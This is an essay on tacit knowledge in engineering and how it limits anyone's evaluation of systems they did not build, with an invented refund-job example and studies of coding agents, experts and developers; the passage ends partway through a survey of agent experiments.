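# Tacit knowledge and the ability of engineers to evaluate systems they did not build

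## The question and the terms it needs

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that somebody has recorded in code, documents, drawings or rules for others to read. The philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowing in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), and writers on crafts, laboratories and companies have used it since.

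Knowledge stays tacit for two reasons. Some of it cannot be put into words, as when most people recognise a friend's face in a crowd but could not list the features they go by. Other knowledge could be stated but hasn't been, because no one asked or because it seemed too obvious to write down. The boundary between the two kinds can move. When the Japanese company Matsushita began work on a home bread-making machine in 1985, its engineers could not get the kneading right. Ikuko Tanaka, who worked on the machine's software, apprenticed herself to a hotel's head baker and, after a period of practice, noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. After a year of trials, the team had a prototype that made the same movement.

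Anyone who depends on engineered systems has reason to ask how much of the knowledge behind a working system is tacit, and whether engineers can judge and correct a system they did not build. An engineer who comes to a system from outside can read the explicit part. She learns the rest by asking the builders or working on the system herself, and sometimes she does not learn it at all. Evaluating a system means judging whether it does what is needed and whether engineers can safely change it. A careful reader can do this from the record if the tacit part is small, but may miss a fact the evaluation depends on if it is large.

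Engineers have always inherited machines from other people, and the same questions arise for a submarine or a reactor whose designers have retired. These questions have become more pressing in software because AI systems now write part of the code. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) draws on a collection of 932,791 changes that such systems proposed on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. There may be no person who worked out the code in such a change line by line and could explain it.

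### How a software change reaches users

Programmers keep a system's code in a repository, a shared store that also holds the history of its changes. To change the code, a programmer first makes a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect the main version, and saves her edits there in steps called commits.

She also writes tests. A test is a small program that runs part of the system on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Google's *Testing Overview* argues that automated tests remain useful after they are written because everyone on the team can run them and benefits when they catch a fault. Some tests cover one small piece of code and run very fast. Others run several real components together. Google's *Larger Testing* counts these among the company's main protections against risk, though they bring their own difficulties.

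Many tests cannot use the real services that the code depends on. In *Test Doubles*, a chapter on practice at Google, Trenk and Bly give the example of a shop that charges credit cards, where a test that charged a real card would incur transaction fees on every run. Programmers therefore replace the service with a stand-in, called a test double. One kind of double is the fake, a simplified version that behaves like the real service but is unfit for actual use. A fake's usefulness depends on how closely it matches the real service, which Trenk and Bly call its fidelity. Where the two differ, a test can pass with the fake while the same code fails with the real service. Trenk and Bly recommend running the same tests against both, and they want the team that owns the real service to maintain the fake, since that team knows when the service's behaviour changes.

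When the code and tests are ready, the programmer opens a pull request, which submits a proposed change to the shared code base for review. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists what a reviewer sees: a description of the change, the commits, the results of automated checks, and the "diff", which shows the lines the author added or removed. In code review, someone other than the author reads the proposal before the team accepts it. The reviewer comments on particular lines and the author revises. A maintainer, a person responsible for the code base, decides whether to accept the change and, if so, merges the branch into the main version.

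After merging the code, the team still has to release it to users by building a version that can run and installing it on the machines that serve them. The team then watches the system and repairs faults, including some that no one had thought to test for. In Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, an engineer describes one such fault. A timeout is the longest that one program will wait for another to answer. In his system, a few requests timed out just after each new release and hardly ever at other times. He found that the timeout, which was about 20 milliseconds, also covered setting up a secure connection. That took longer than the limit, and only a freshly started server had to do it. The team first raised the limit, and later had each server open its connections before taking any traffic. Both repairs changed the system, and somebody had to understand the fault before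 making either.

### What a coding agent does in that sequence

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises code with little step-by-step direction. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) contrasts this with the older practice of prompting a model for one piece of code at a time and guiding it throughout. With an agent, the developer hands over a task and gets back a finished proposal.

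There are several ways to start the agent. A maintainer may assign it an "issue", a written fault report or request for a change. The agent then does the work and opens the pull request. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* describes this as the pattern for Copilot, GitHub's own agent, whereas developers start others, such as OpenAI Codex and Claude Code, directly from their programming tools. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, an organisation can also run Copilot on a schedule or have it respond automatically to new issues.

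The agent does most of what a programmer would do between the assignment and the pull request. It searches the repository, draws up a plan, edits code on a branch, and runs the tests in its own temporary environment. It may repeat these steps several times before anyone looks at the work. Until recently, Copilot had to deliver its work as a pull request. GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) explains that since the spring of 2026 the agent has been able to work on a branch without one, and the developer decides whether to open one after seeing the diff. A person still reviews the result, and GitHub tells its customers to do so as they would for any contributor, then approve and merge once they are satisfied.

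The information available to the agent matters a good deal to the question of tacit knowledge. By default, Copilot sees only the repository it is working in, including its issues and past pull requests. The repository's owners can widen this access and store written instructions about how the project builds and tests its code. On some plans, the agent can also keep notes on details it has worked out. All of this is explicit knowledge, or becomes so when somebody writes it down. GitHub counts it as an advantage that each of the agent's steps appears in a commit or a log, while decisions from a live session between a developer and an assistant are lost unless someone commits them. This is a vendor's argument for its own product, and it is fair but limited, because a log of the agent's work cannot contain facts the agent never had.

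### Three levels of evaluation

"Does it work?" can mean three things, and an engineer may be able to answer one of them and not the others.

- *Does it behave correctly on the cases tried?* Someone ran the system, or followed the code by hand, on particular inputs and compared the outcome with what they expected.
- *Does it do what is needed in the world?* The system serves its purpose with real users, real money and real equipment, including in situations that nobody tried.
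- *Could I repair or change it?* The person asking understands the system well enough to find the cause of a failure, and to alter one part without breaking another.

A long list of passing tests may cover fewer cases than it appears to. Trenk and Bly give the example of a program that sorts numbers and a test that replaces the sorting routine with a stand-in. The test can confirm that the program called for a sort, but not that the numbers came out in order. Even a thorough set of tests compares the system with its author's expectations, which may be wrong.

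To judge what is needed, an engineer has to know things outside the code, including what the users are trying to do, how neighbouring systems behave, and which failures cost money and which are a nuisance. Some of this may be written in a specification, a statement of what the system must do, but often much of it is not.

Repair differs from both because it depends partly on the engineer. One engineer may easily fix a program that her colleague can't understand, and a system can serve its users well for years even though nobody still at the company could safely change it. An engineer can also thoroughly understand a system that does the wrong thing.

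### An invented example: the nightly refunds

In this invented example, a retailer runs a job every night at two o'clock. The job sends each refund that staff approved during the day to a bank gateway, the bank's interface for payment orders. The gateway treats every request as a new refund, so a request that arrives twice pays the customer twice. Sometimes the gateway responds too slowly, the job stops waiting, and the refund stays listed as unpaid.

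One engineer has looked after the job for six years and knows that it must never retry automatically. In the morning she compares the list with the bank's statement and resends only what is missing. No one has written the rule down. A newcomer reading the code sees that the program stops after one attempt, which looks like an oversight.

Because refunds keep failing, a colleague opens an issue asking for the job to handle timeouts and assigns it to a coding agent. The agent makes the job retry once after a timeout and adds a test. In the test, a fake gateway accepts a refund of 40 euros but doesn't reply. The job waits, sends the request again and receives a confirmation, and the test checks that the customer has received 40 euros. The fake ignores the duplicate request because whoever wrote it assumed that any bank would recognise a repeated refund. The test therefore passes, even though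 the real gateway would have paid the customer 80 euros.

The agent's change is reasonable. Amazon lists retries among its three essential tools for surviving brief failures, since the same request often succeeds a moment later. But *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft internet standard, explains that after a timeout the sender cannot tell whether the request took effect or whether it is safe to repeat. The request may have been lost on the way, in which case sending it again is right, or the bank may have paid and only the reply was lost.

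Their remedy is an idempotency key, a unique value that the sender attaches to each request so that the receiver can recognise a repeat. (An operation is "idempotent" if repeating it has no further effect.) Several payment companies already use such keys. According to Adyen's *API idempotency*, a sender who repeats a request with the same key gets the first answer back and no second payment. Adyen also refuses, by default, refunds that add up to more than the original charge, so a full refund could not go out twice even without a key. The invented gateway has neither protection, but it is not far-fetched. Payssion, a smaller payment provider, recommends keys in its *Idempotency key*, especially for partial refunds, so that retries do not go through as separate refunds and lose money.

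AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, publicly advises developers to run a step such as charging a card at most once, with retries disabled, and to do the same for calls to any service that cannot recognise a repeated call. The retailer's repository lacks the specific fact that this gateway is such a service, which could be recorded in one sentence.

The result is a silent defect, an error that passes the available checks and gives no visible sign of failure. The job's log now shows success on nights when it used to show a timeout, so the colleague who opened the issue sees an apparent improvement. Customers who receive too much money may not report it. The defect goes unnoticed until someone compares the refunds with the bank's statement, and the engineer may have stopped doing that because the list of unpaid refunds is now empty.

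| Check | Correct on the cases tried? | Does what is needed? | Could I repair or change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with the fake gateway | Yes, as the fake behaves | No | No |
| Review by a colleague who knows only the repository | Partly, by reading | No, unless he asks how the bank handles a repeat | Partly: he can edit the code but lacks the rule |
| Review by the engineer who knows the rule | Yes, by reading | Yes | Yes |
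| Test against the bank's own trial system | Yes | For repeated requests, if that system matches the live one | No |
| Comparison with the bank's statement after release | Only for the nights that have passed | Yes, once the money has gone | No |

The row for the colleague's review is the uncertain one. If he has met the general rule elsewhere, he may stop at the words "send again" next to a payment and ask what the bank does with a duplicate. The diff doesn't contain the answer, so he has to ask the bank or find the one person who knows. If she has left and the bank's documentation doesn't cover the point, he can still find out by experiment, but only if he realizes there is something to find out.

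Repairing the system takes more than finding the fault. Deleting the retry stops the double payments, but some refunds then go unpaid again. Whoever deletes it therefore needs the engineer's morning routine for checking the statement, which she also kept in her head. She could write down part of that routine in an afternoon. She might not be able to write down another part. She can usually tell from the statement whether a missing refund is lost or merely late, but when someone asks her how, she says that it depends. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that the most important part of what programmers know about their programs is of this second kind.

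## What builders know that documents leave out

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, took his account of what programmers know from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. He argued against the view that people act intelligently only by first considering some truth or rule and then acting on it. In his example, a clever chess player gives a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent can recite them all on demand but may still play badly, because he doesn't notice which maxim fits the position or doesn't see how to apply it.

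Someone who has rules but doesn't know when to use them might be given another rule that says when. He could apply that rule well or badly too, so he would need a rule for applying it, and so on without end. *Acting Automatically* (Hertzberg, 2023) explains the same regress with an instruction manual. A reader who follows a printed step for driving in a screw already knows what a screwdriver is and how to use one. If all skill came from instructions, she would need more instructions for following these. Some skills must therefore work without instructions.

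The regress matters to anyone who inherits a system, because a design document is a set of statements. An engineer can read that a program has a feature and still not recognise when she needs it.

Ryle held that one can always, in principle, explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, and he thought written maxims were useful to people who are still learning. But he denied that a person gains the skill by accepting the maxims. On his view, a document could be complete and still leave its reader unable to do the work.

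Philosophers still dispute the distinction. Some reply that knowing how might be a silent grasp of truths that doesn't require separately consulting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* answers that this begs the question against Ryle. Snowdon, in a later address also called *Knowing How and Knowing That*, doubts that there are two types of knowledge. The dispute matters little for a handover. Even if the weak chess player just hasn't grasped the maxims in the right way, he still needs practice, and another page of maxims won't help him.

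Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, went further than Ryle and tried to explain why people cannot put some of what they know into words. His example is a cyclist who can ride but cannot tell how he keeps his balance. His explanation is that people rely on many details while attending to something else, and can report only what they attend to. If they turn their whole attention to one of the details, it loses its meaning. His best-known sentence, from *The Tacit Dimension*, is that "we can know more than we can tell". The engineer in the refund example attends to whether a payment is lost or merely late. She may be relying on dates, amounts or the order of entries in the bank's statement, which she has never studied for their own sake, so when she says that it depends, she may be reporting all that she can.

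### The theory of a program

Naur called the programmer's knowledge a theory, in a sense he took from Ryle. A person who has a theory of an activity can do it well, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. In one of his examples, a student who has the theory of Newton's mechanics can do more than recite that force equals mass times acceleration. She understands how the law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognises similar cases when she meets them. Naur believed that no one can reduce such similarities, or those between faces, tunes or tastes of wine, to criteria.

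He supported this with two cases, which came from his own experience or from people with first-hand knowledge.

The first example concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written a compiler that worked very well. Group B needed one for a slightly larger language on a different computer and decided to build on group A's. Under a contract, group A supplied the annotated program text, much written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Group B worked out how to add the new features and sent its proposals to group A for review. In several major cases, the proposals made no use of facilities that were built into the compiler's structure and discussed at length in its documentation. Instead, group B had designed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Group A's members saw this at once and suggested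 simple solutions within the existing structure.

Group B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in the same organisation later took over the compiler without guidance from group A. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that all kinds of additions had made it ineffective.

Group B's patches might well have passed every test. As Naur points out, programmers can usually produce a given change in a program's behaviour in many correct ways. Some fit the design and others are added without regard to it, and only someone who has the theory can tell which is which. A poor fit causes trouble later, when somebody has to change the program again. More encouragingly, Group A evaluated designs that it had not made, and did so quickly and, on Naur's account, well. Its members knew the system that the proposals had to fit.

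The other case is a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. Its producer adapted each delivery to the customer's sensors and displays. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full time for several years, starting during its design. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated program text, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran particular installations had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, but still regularly ran into difficulties. The first group traced these difficulties to a poor understanding of the existing documents and resolved them easily.

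From these cases, Naur concluded that the programmer's knowledge goes beyond the documents in three areas:

- *How the program relates to the world.* The programmer can say what each part of the program corresponds to outside it. She can also take anything outside and say where the program deals with it, or that the program leaves it out. In the refund job, the single attempt at payment corresponds to the bank's practice of treating every request as new.
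- *Why each part is as it is.* She can justify the program text. She may cite design rules, estimates or the alternatives she considered, but somebody had to judge that those rules and estimates applied, and Naur thought this judgement always rests on direct, intuitive knowledge. This is Ryle's regress again.
- *How to change it.* When a new demand arrives, she sees which of the program's existing facilities it resembles, and designs the change accordingly.

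By Naur's definition, a programmer who has the theory of a system can answer questions about it, so anyone can write her answers down. But she cannot write down every answer in advance, because she doesn't know what people will ask. The retailer's engineer could have explained the rule about retries, but nobody knew to ask her.

### Program life, death and revival

If the theory exists only in people, a program's condition depends on who maintains it. Naur calls a program alive while a team that has its theory controls it and decides on its changes, and dead once that team breaks up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and users may notice nothing until they ask for a change that nobody can make intelligently.

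New programmers can keep a program alive if they join while the old team is still there. Naur compares this with learning a musical instrument, where the student mostly learns by playing under a teacher's guidance. Reading the program's text and documents is not enough, so the newcomer works beside people who have the theory of the program, sees how they handle odd behaviour and requests for change, and discusses with them how the program relates to the world it serves.

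Naur uses "revival" to mean a new team rebuilding the theory of a dead program, and he calls revival from documentation alone "strictly impossible". A few lines later he says more mildly that revival is "at best costly" and may produce a theory that differs from the original and doesn't quite match the program text. He would rather discard the text and let the new team solve the problem afresh, which he expects to cost no more and possibly less.

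The two statements are compatible if recovering the original theory is impossible, while building another that more or less fits is possible but takes a lot of work. An engineer evaluating an inherited system needs a theory that is good enough for the decisions she has to make. It need not match the builders' theory, and it does not always have to cover the whole program. The danger is that the new theory may be wrong in a place that nobody checks. If a newcomer to the refund job takes the single attempt for an oversight, the rest of the code will be consistent with that reading.

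### Copying a laser from written instructions

Naur's cases come from programming, where a poor grasp of the design may not show for years. It showed much sooner when physicists tried to copy a laser, because the copy either worked or didn't. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had first operated one in 1968 and announced it early in 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed scientists there, and later at the five North American laboratories where the technique had come from.

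No one Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and the literature was considerable. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from people who had built one themselves, through visits, telephone calls and exchanges of staff. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a working laser, and both failed.

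The builders did not fully understand their own lasers. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory recalled that another team's laser worked because of a property of its transformer that everyone then thought insignificant. He could see this only because of his earlier experience. In another case, a laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British laboratory found the shapes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both methods worked perfectly well. Collins thought that conversation between the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

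Scientists also withheld information. Some answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. One scientist told Collins that he had "always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The early articles were meant mainly to claim priority. A much fuller one appeared later, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and a team at an American university set out to build a laser from it. The team first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

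This is good evidence that the papers then available did not enable people to build the laser. It is weaker evidence that no paper could have, because the authors deliberately left things out and did not know which details mattered. Collins allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything.

Collins found a similar pattern in a later case without the same rivalry, described in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). Physicists in Moscow had measured how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses its energy, and for about twenty years no one in the West could match their figure. Collins followed a Glasgow group that visited Moscow and later hosted one of the Russian physicists. The group came to believe the result within days of watching the Russians work, but did not obtain a comparable value itself until June 1999. One member, who had learned the technique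 by working alongside others, later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Collins later decided that his early writings had run together several kinds of tacit knowledge. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, separates three.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". People keep it secret, or don't realise that someone else needs it. They could write it down, at least a bit at a time. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is in a person's body and brain, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. The rider cannot describe it, but scientists could in principle work it out. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. The usual examples are the rules of a language and the judgement a cyclist needs in traffic. Collins foresees no way to make this kind explicit, though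 he does not rule out a future discovery.

The three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together, and they feel alike to the person who lacks them. A learner can get the other two kinds only through contact with people who have them, and the same is true of relational knowledge until somebody writes it down. Collins now says that much of what the laser builders had to learn from each other was relational.

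Collins uses a master baker to show how the kinds of tacit knowledge mix. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, as Matsushita's did with the twist in the dough. But Collins says that judging how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable is collective knowledge, which no machine can take over. If he is right, this matters particularly for evaluation, because deciding whether a system does what is needed involves the same sort of judgement.

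The refund job and Naur's cases can be sorted in the same way. The sorting is an interpretation, since Collins did not discuss them.

| What the person knows | Kind | How someone else could get it |
|---|---|---|
| The refund job must never retry automatically | Relational | Read one sentence |
| Whether a missing refund is lost or merely late | Relational and somatic | Work beside the engineer, or study many old statements |
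| How late a refund can be before customers feel cheated | Collective | Spend time with the retailer's customers and staff |
| Which documented facilities of the compiler suit a new feature | Mostly relational | Ask group A about each proposal |
| Where to look for a fault in the monitoring system | Relational and somatic | Work on the system for years |
| What counts as a simple and well-structured compiler | Largely collective | Work among programmers who share the standard |

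Knowledge of the compiler's facilities is the hardest to classify. Group A had written about them at length, so in one sense nothing about them was tacit, but group B didn't know which pages were relevant to its problem. Collins calls this "mismatched salience", where one party doesn't realise what the other needs to hear and the other doesn't know what to ask. He counts it as relational tacit knowledge, and group A could correct the problem in a sentence once it had a proposal to look at. Doing this beforehand for every feature that someone might want to add would have been much harder.

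### How far the argument holds

Two cases are not much evidence. Naur did not compare teams that had only documents with teams that also had the builders' advice, and no one else checked what he reports. The compiler's designers were the ones who judged that group B's patches would have ruined it, and they also reported its condition ten years later. In the monitoring case, the fault-finders had been there since the design stage, but they had also worked on the system full time for years, so their advantage may owe as much to practice as to early involvement.

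Naur rejected published claims for programming methods because nobody had tested the methods in controlled experiments, and he complained that most reports only described and recommended them. By that standard, his own paper gives a plausible explanation of something many programmers will recognise, but does not test it.

Naur also concedes that the situation in which revival would be "strictly impossible" rarely arises, because an organisation would be unlikely to give a dead program to people who knew nothing of the original team's theory. Most inherited systems therefore come with someone who knows part of that theory, such as a former colleague who can still be reached or a tester who remembers an old fault. The concession is reasonable for programs that people wrote, but it is less secure for code written by an agent, because there may never have been a team that had the theory.

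Naur's claim about similarity has held up less well. He argued that only a person who has the theory can see that a new demand resembles something the program already does, because no one can state the criteria for similarity. Faces were one of his examples, but computers now recognise faces after learning from large numbers of photographs, without anyone writing out the criteria. So even if Naur was right that people cannot write the rules, a machine may still be able to learn the similarity. A coding agent that has learned from a great deal of code might well find a facility that group B overlooked.

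A defender of Naur could reply that he meant similarity between aspects of the world. An agent that has seen only the retailer's repository has no examples of how this bank behaves. Having a theory also includes being able to justify what one does, and a system can spot similarities well without giving a reviewer reasons he can check. *Holding A Theory*, a programmer's essay on Naur, describes language models as having no theory of the program they extend but being extremely good at following the traces of a theory in existing code. This is one programmer's impression, not backed by measurements, and the models keep changing.

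Language models are also a difficulty for Collins. The rules of language are a standard example of collective knowledge, yet these models write fluent prose without having grown up in any society. Collins answers by distinguishing doing from knowing. Machines can do many things, he says, but we should not speak of them as having knowledge, because they do not share our social life. Training a model on text has also not made the rules explicit. But the distinction between doing and knowing doesn't help an engineer who wants to know whether an agent will respect an unwritten standard, because her question is about what the agent does.

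The most important practical objection is that much engineering knowledge has simply not been written down. *Holding A Theory* makes this case against Naur. It argues that theory is spread across people, organisations, documents and the code itself, and that a careful reader can learn part of a program's theory from the program. In Naur's compiler example, group B had the information but could not tell what was relevant. If the compiler offered simple ways to add features, group A could have documented them in a way that taught people to use them.

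Better documents would surely have helped group B, but mostly with extensions that group A had foreseen, and Naur's third area is about demands that nobody foresaw. There is also a limit to how much a reader can be asked to sort through, since she has to judge whether each added page is relevant. Group B already had a long discussion of the right facilities.

Collins's category of relational tacit knowledge allows for most of the objection, although he finds it the least interesting kind in theory. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, thinks it deserves more attention, because secrets and other unspoken facts show that the line between tacit and explicit knowledge is unclear. *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* (2015) questions how Collins defines and names the relational kind. An engineering manager can do more about this kind than about the others.

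The engineer could have explained the missing rule, but that doesn't help the newcomer who changes the refund job. Whether knowledge can be put into words matters before she leaves, while somebody can still ask her. How much an organisation can preserve by asking depends on how much of what she knows she could explain but hasn't. Neither Naur nor Collins estimated that amount, though other researchers have since tried to measure it.

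## How much of the knowledge is tacit

Nobody can give a single percentage for the tacit part of what engineers know, because knowledge has no natural unit. The code and documents of the refund job might run to thousands of lines, while the missing rule fits in one sentence. That sentence is a tiny share of the words, but measured by the money lost when somebody changes the job, it may matter more than everything in the repository.

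The tacit share also depends on the reader and her task. A newcomer who has worked on payments elsewhere already has some of the missing knowledge, so she has less to find out about the same repository. If she only wants to reword the log messages, she needs none of it. The share can change when someone writes a rule down, or when the bank changes its practice and nobody updates the notes.

Researchers have therefore measured narrower things. Some have counted the steps that experts leave out when they describe a task, or recorded what developers have to ask their colleagues. Others have compared how well a coding agent performs with and without a project's unwritten rules. Each result holds for one group of people or set of agents doing one kind of work.

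### The claim that most of it is tacit

Writers on software often repeat that most of the knowledge in their field is tacit. *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) says that Rus and Lindvall "show" this, citing their *Guest Editors' Introduction* (2002) in the magazine IEEE Software. The introduction was about knowledge management, the effort to collect what an organisation's staff know and make it available to others. Such introductions usually survey a field, so this would be an unusual place to publish a measurement.

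The same two researchers had made the claim a year earlier in a longer report, *Knowledge Management in Software Engineering* (Rus, Lindvall and Sinha, 2001). They wrote that the majority of knowledge is tacit and resides in employees' brains, and a few pages later that most of it will never become explicit. They gave no figure or citation for either statement, although they did cite sources for neighbouring claims, including Henninger's finding that people in software organisations spent 40% of their time searching for and accessing information. That figure doesn't measure how much knowledge is tacit, because people also spend time looking for written information.

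Rus and colleagues gave two explanations for why developers don't write down what they know. The first is a lack of time, which would mean that developers could write it down if their managers let them. The second is that most tacit knowledge is tacit "in the most extreme way" and therefore difficult to express, in which case more time would not help much. A manager deciding whether to pay for better documents needs to know which explanation applies to her team.

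The claim is a judgement by people who knew the field well. It may be true, but later writers who cite it as a finding overstate the evidence for it.

### What experts see without being able to list it

Psychologists have better measurements, though most come from outside software. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon tested a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position from a real game for five seconds, then tried to rebuild it from memory. In middle-game positions with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had with real positions.

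The master therefore didn't have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that he saw familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and remembered each group as one item. To find the groups, they timed how he placed the pieces. He put down several in quick succession, and a pause of about two seconds or more suggested that he was starting another group. By the usual estimate, a chess master has stored some 50,000 such patterns. Players learn them through years of practice and recognise them so fast that they probably cannot observe themselves doing it.

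The study tested only three players, and later research has weakened one part of its result. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined studies from several fields and found that experts keep some advantage even with random material. This still fits chunk theory, since a few small patterns will occur by chance on a shuffled board.

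Chase and Simon describe an older finding, by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, that is more relevant to judging a chess position than to remembering one. Masters considered about as many possible moves as weaker players did, but considered better ones. Weaker players spent much of their time working out the consequences of bad moves. If the same holds for code, an experienced reviewer may check no more possibilities than a novice, and may still find the fault because she checks the right ones.

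Elliot Soloway and Kate Ehrlich brought this line of research to programming in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984). They gave beginning and advanced students short programs with one line missing and asked them to fill it in. Some of the programs followed the usual conventions, while others worked but broke a convention, for example by using a variable called MAX to hold the smallest number found so far. The advanced students did much better than the beginners on the conventional programs, but their lead was much smaller on the others.

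In both cases the program contained everything the students needed, but it matched the advanced students' expectations better in one case than in the other. Many programmers hold these expectations tacitly, but the expectations are not limited to the people who built a particular system. An outsider with enough experience already has them, which is one reason she can often make sense of code she has never seen.

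The same expectations can mislead her when a system breaks convention for a good reason. In the refund job, a program that gives up after one attempt looks wrong to someone who knows how programs usually handle timeouts. Soloway and Ehrlich used very short programs, so their experiment cannot show how often this happens in a large system.

### What experts leave out when they explain

Cognitive task analysis comes closest to producing a percentage for how much of an expert's knowledge is tacit. Researchers interview and observe experts to identify decisions they make but don't report. An interviewer takes the expert through a task step by step and asks at each point what she noticed, what else she might have done and how she chose.

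*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark et al., 2012) compared ten trauma surgeons' descriptions of how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury, into the main artery of the thigh. Four surgeons described the procedure from memory, and five described it with instruments and visual aids at hand. The researchers interviewed the tenth using cognitive task analysis, and another surgeon approved the resulting account. Measured against that account, the other nine surgeons left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps.

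Clark, David Feldon and others had earlier offered an explanation in the handbook chapter *Cognitive Task Analysis* (2008). As people practise a skill, their decisions become automatic and they stop noticing them. An expert may then describe fully what she does with her hands but explain poorly how she decides, and she may still believe that her account is complete.

The 70% figure applies to a small number of surgeons and one procedure. The complete list of steps came from an interview, so any decisions that none of the surgeons could state are missing from it, and the researchers could not count them as omissions. The 70% is therefore an estimate of what experts fail to mention but can state under good questioning. It does not measure how much they cannot state at all.

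Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, held such interviews with five senior software engineers, spending 40 minutes with each. The engineers broke a familiar task into steps and picked out those that required judgement. One recalled a web application that got stuck in an endless loop on the live system without showing an error, because the software it was built on suppressed the messages. Feng and colleagues wanted a realistic debugging exercise for junior engineers, so they did not need to score what the seniors left out. A count like Clark's would also be harder to make in software, because two engineers looking for the same fault may take quite different steps to find it, whereas surgeons repeat a procedure with a known end.

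### What developers have to ask their colleagues

Thomas LaToza, Gina Venolia and Robert DeLine surveyed and interviewed developers at Microsoft for *Maintaining Mental Models* (2006). About two thirds of respondents agreed that understanding the reasons behind a piece of code was a serious problem. The developers had detailed mental models of their code but rarely made a permanent record of them. When they had a question, they usually tried to answer it from the code first and asked a colleague if that failed.

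Surveys depend on what people remember of their work. *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams* (Andrew Ko, DeLine and Venolia, 2007) instead used direct observation of 17 developers at a large software company, for about 90 minutes each. The researchers noted what each developer wanted to know, where they looked and whether they found it, and sorted the needs into 21 kinds. Developers most often wanted to keep up with their colleagues and with changes to the things they were working on. The searches they most often had to put off concerned design and behaviour: why someone had written the code in a particular way, what the program was supposed to do, or what had caused its present state. Often the only source was a colleague who wasn't available.

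Design rationale, the reasons a system was built one way and not another, was thus hard to find even while the builders were still employed and sat nearby. A count of all questions would have hidden this difficulty, because the most frequent questions were about other things and easier to answer.

When a colleague answers such a question, she answers in words, so most of this knowledge is what Collins calls relational, meaning that someone could have recorded it but nobody had. The developers may have written less down because asking was easy. Both studies took place at large software companies about twenty years ago. Teams spread over several time zones have to type their questions, so they may leave a better record.

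The more serious weakness is that people ask only about gaps they have noticed. The newcomer to the refund job, for example, would have asked nothing for an observer to record. Studies of questions therefore miss the most harmful cases and probably underestimate how much knowledge is missing.

### Coding agents that have the text but not the experience

A coding agent can read a whole repository but has never worked on the team that wrote it. Its failures might therefore show what the repository leaves out. They might equally show that the agent is bad at programming, so a useful experiment has to keep the agent the same and vary the information it is given.

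Kumar and colleagues partly answered the question of how much of the knowledge is tacit. In early 2025, they watched 19 Microsoft developers use an agent on 33 open issues in repositories the developers had already contributed to. The researchers read all 269 instructions the developers typed and marked those containing knowledge that was neither in the issue nor visible in the agent's surroundings. One such instruction, about the range of software versions to support, was "Usually we don't set an upperbound."

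Excluding four issues that developers dropped for unrelated reasons, they solved 14 of the 22 in which they supplied unwritten knowledge and two of the seven in which they did not. That difference is consistent with the knowledge mattering, but with so few issues it could easily be chance. The developers were not randomly assigned to supply knowledge or withhold it, and those who supplied it more often also tended to break the work into smaller steps, an approach associated with success.

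The developers included their own knowledge in 49% of the instructions that asked for new code, and in 65% of those that asked the agent to correct its output. Some of what they knew evidently came to mind only when they saw it violated. They never told the agent some of the other things they knew. One developer realised from how long a test command was taking that the tests were failing, but he carried on by himself without explaining this while the agent found out.

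Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, ran a more controlled experiment. They used programming tasks from specialised projects, in which an agent has to write a missing piece of an existing code base and succeeds only if its code passes every test. OpenHands, an open-source agent running on the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, solved 19.1% of them. The researchers then gave it the source code of everything the correct solution relied on, so it no longer had to find the right files, but it still solved only about 23%. Adding the agent's own summaries of what that code did made little further difference.

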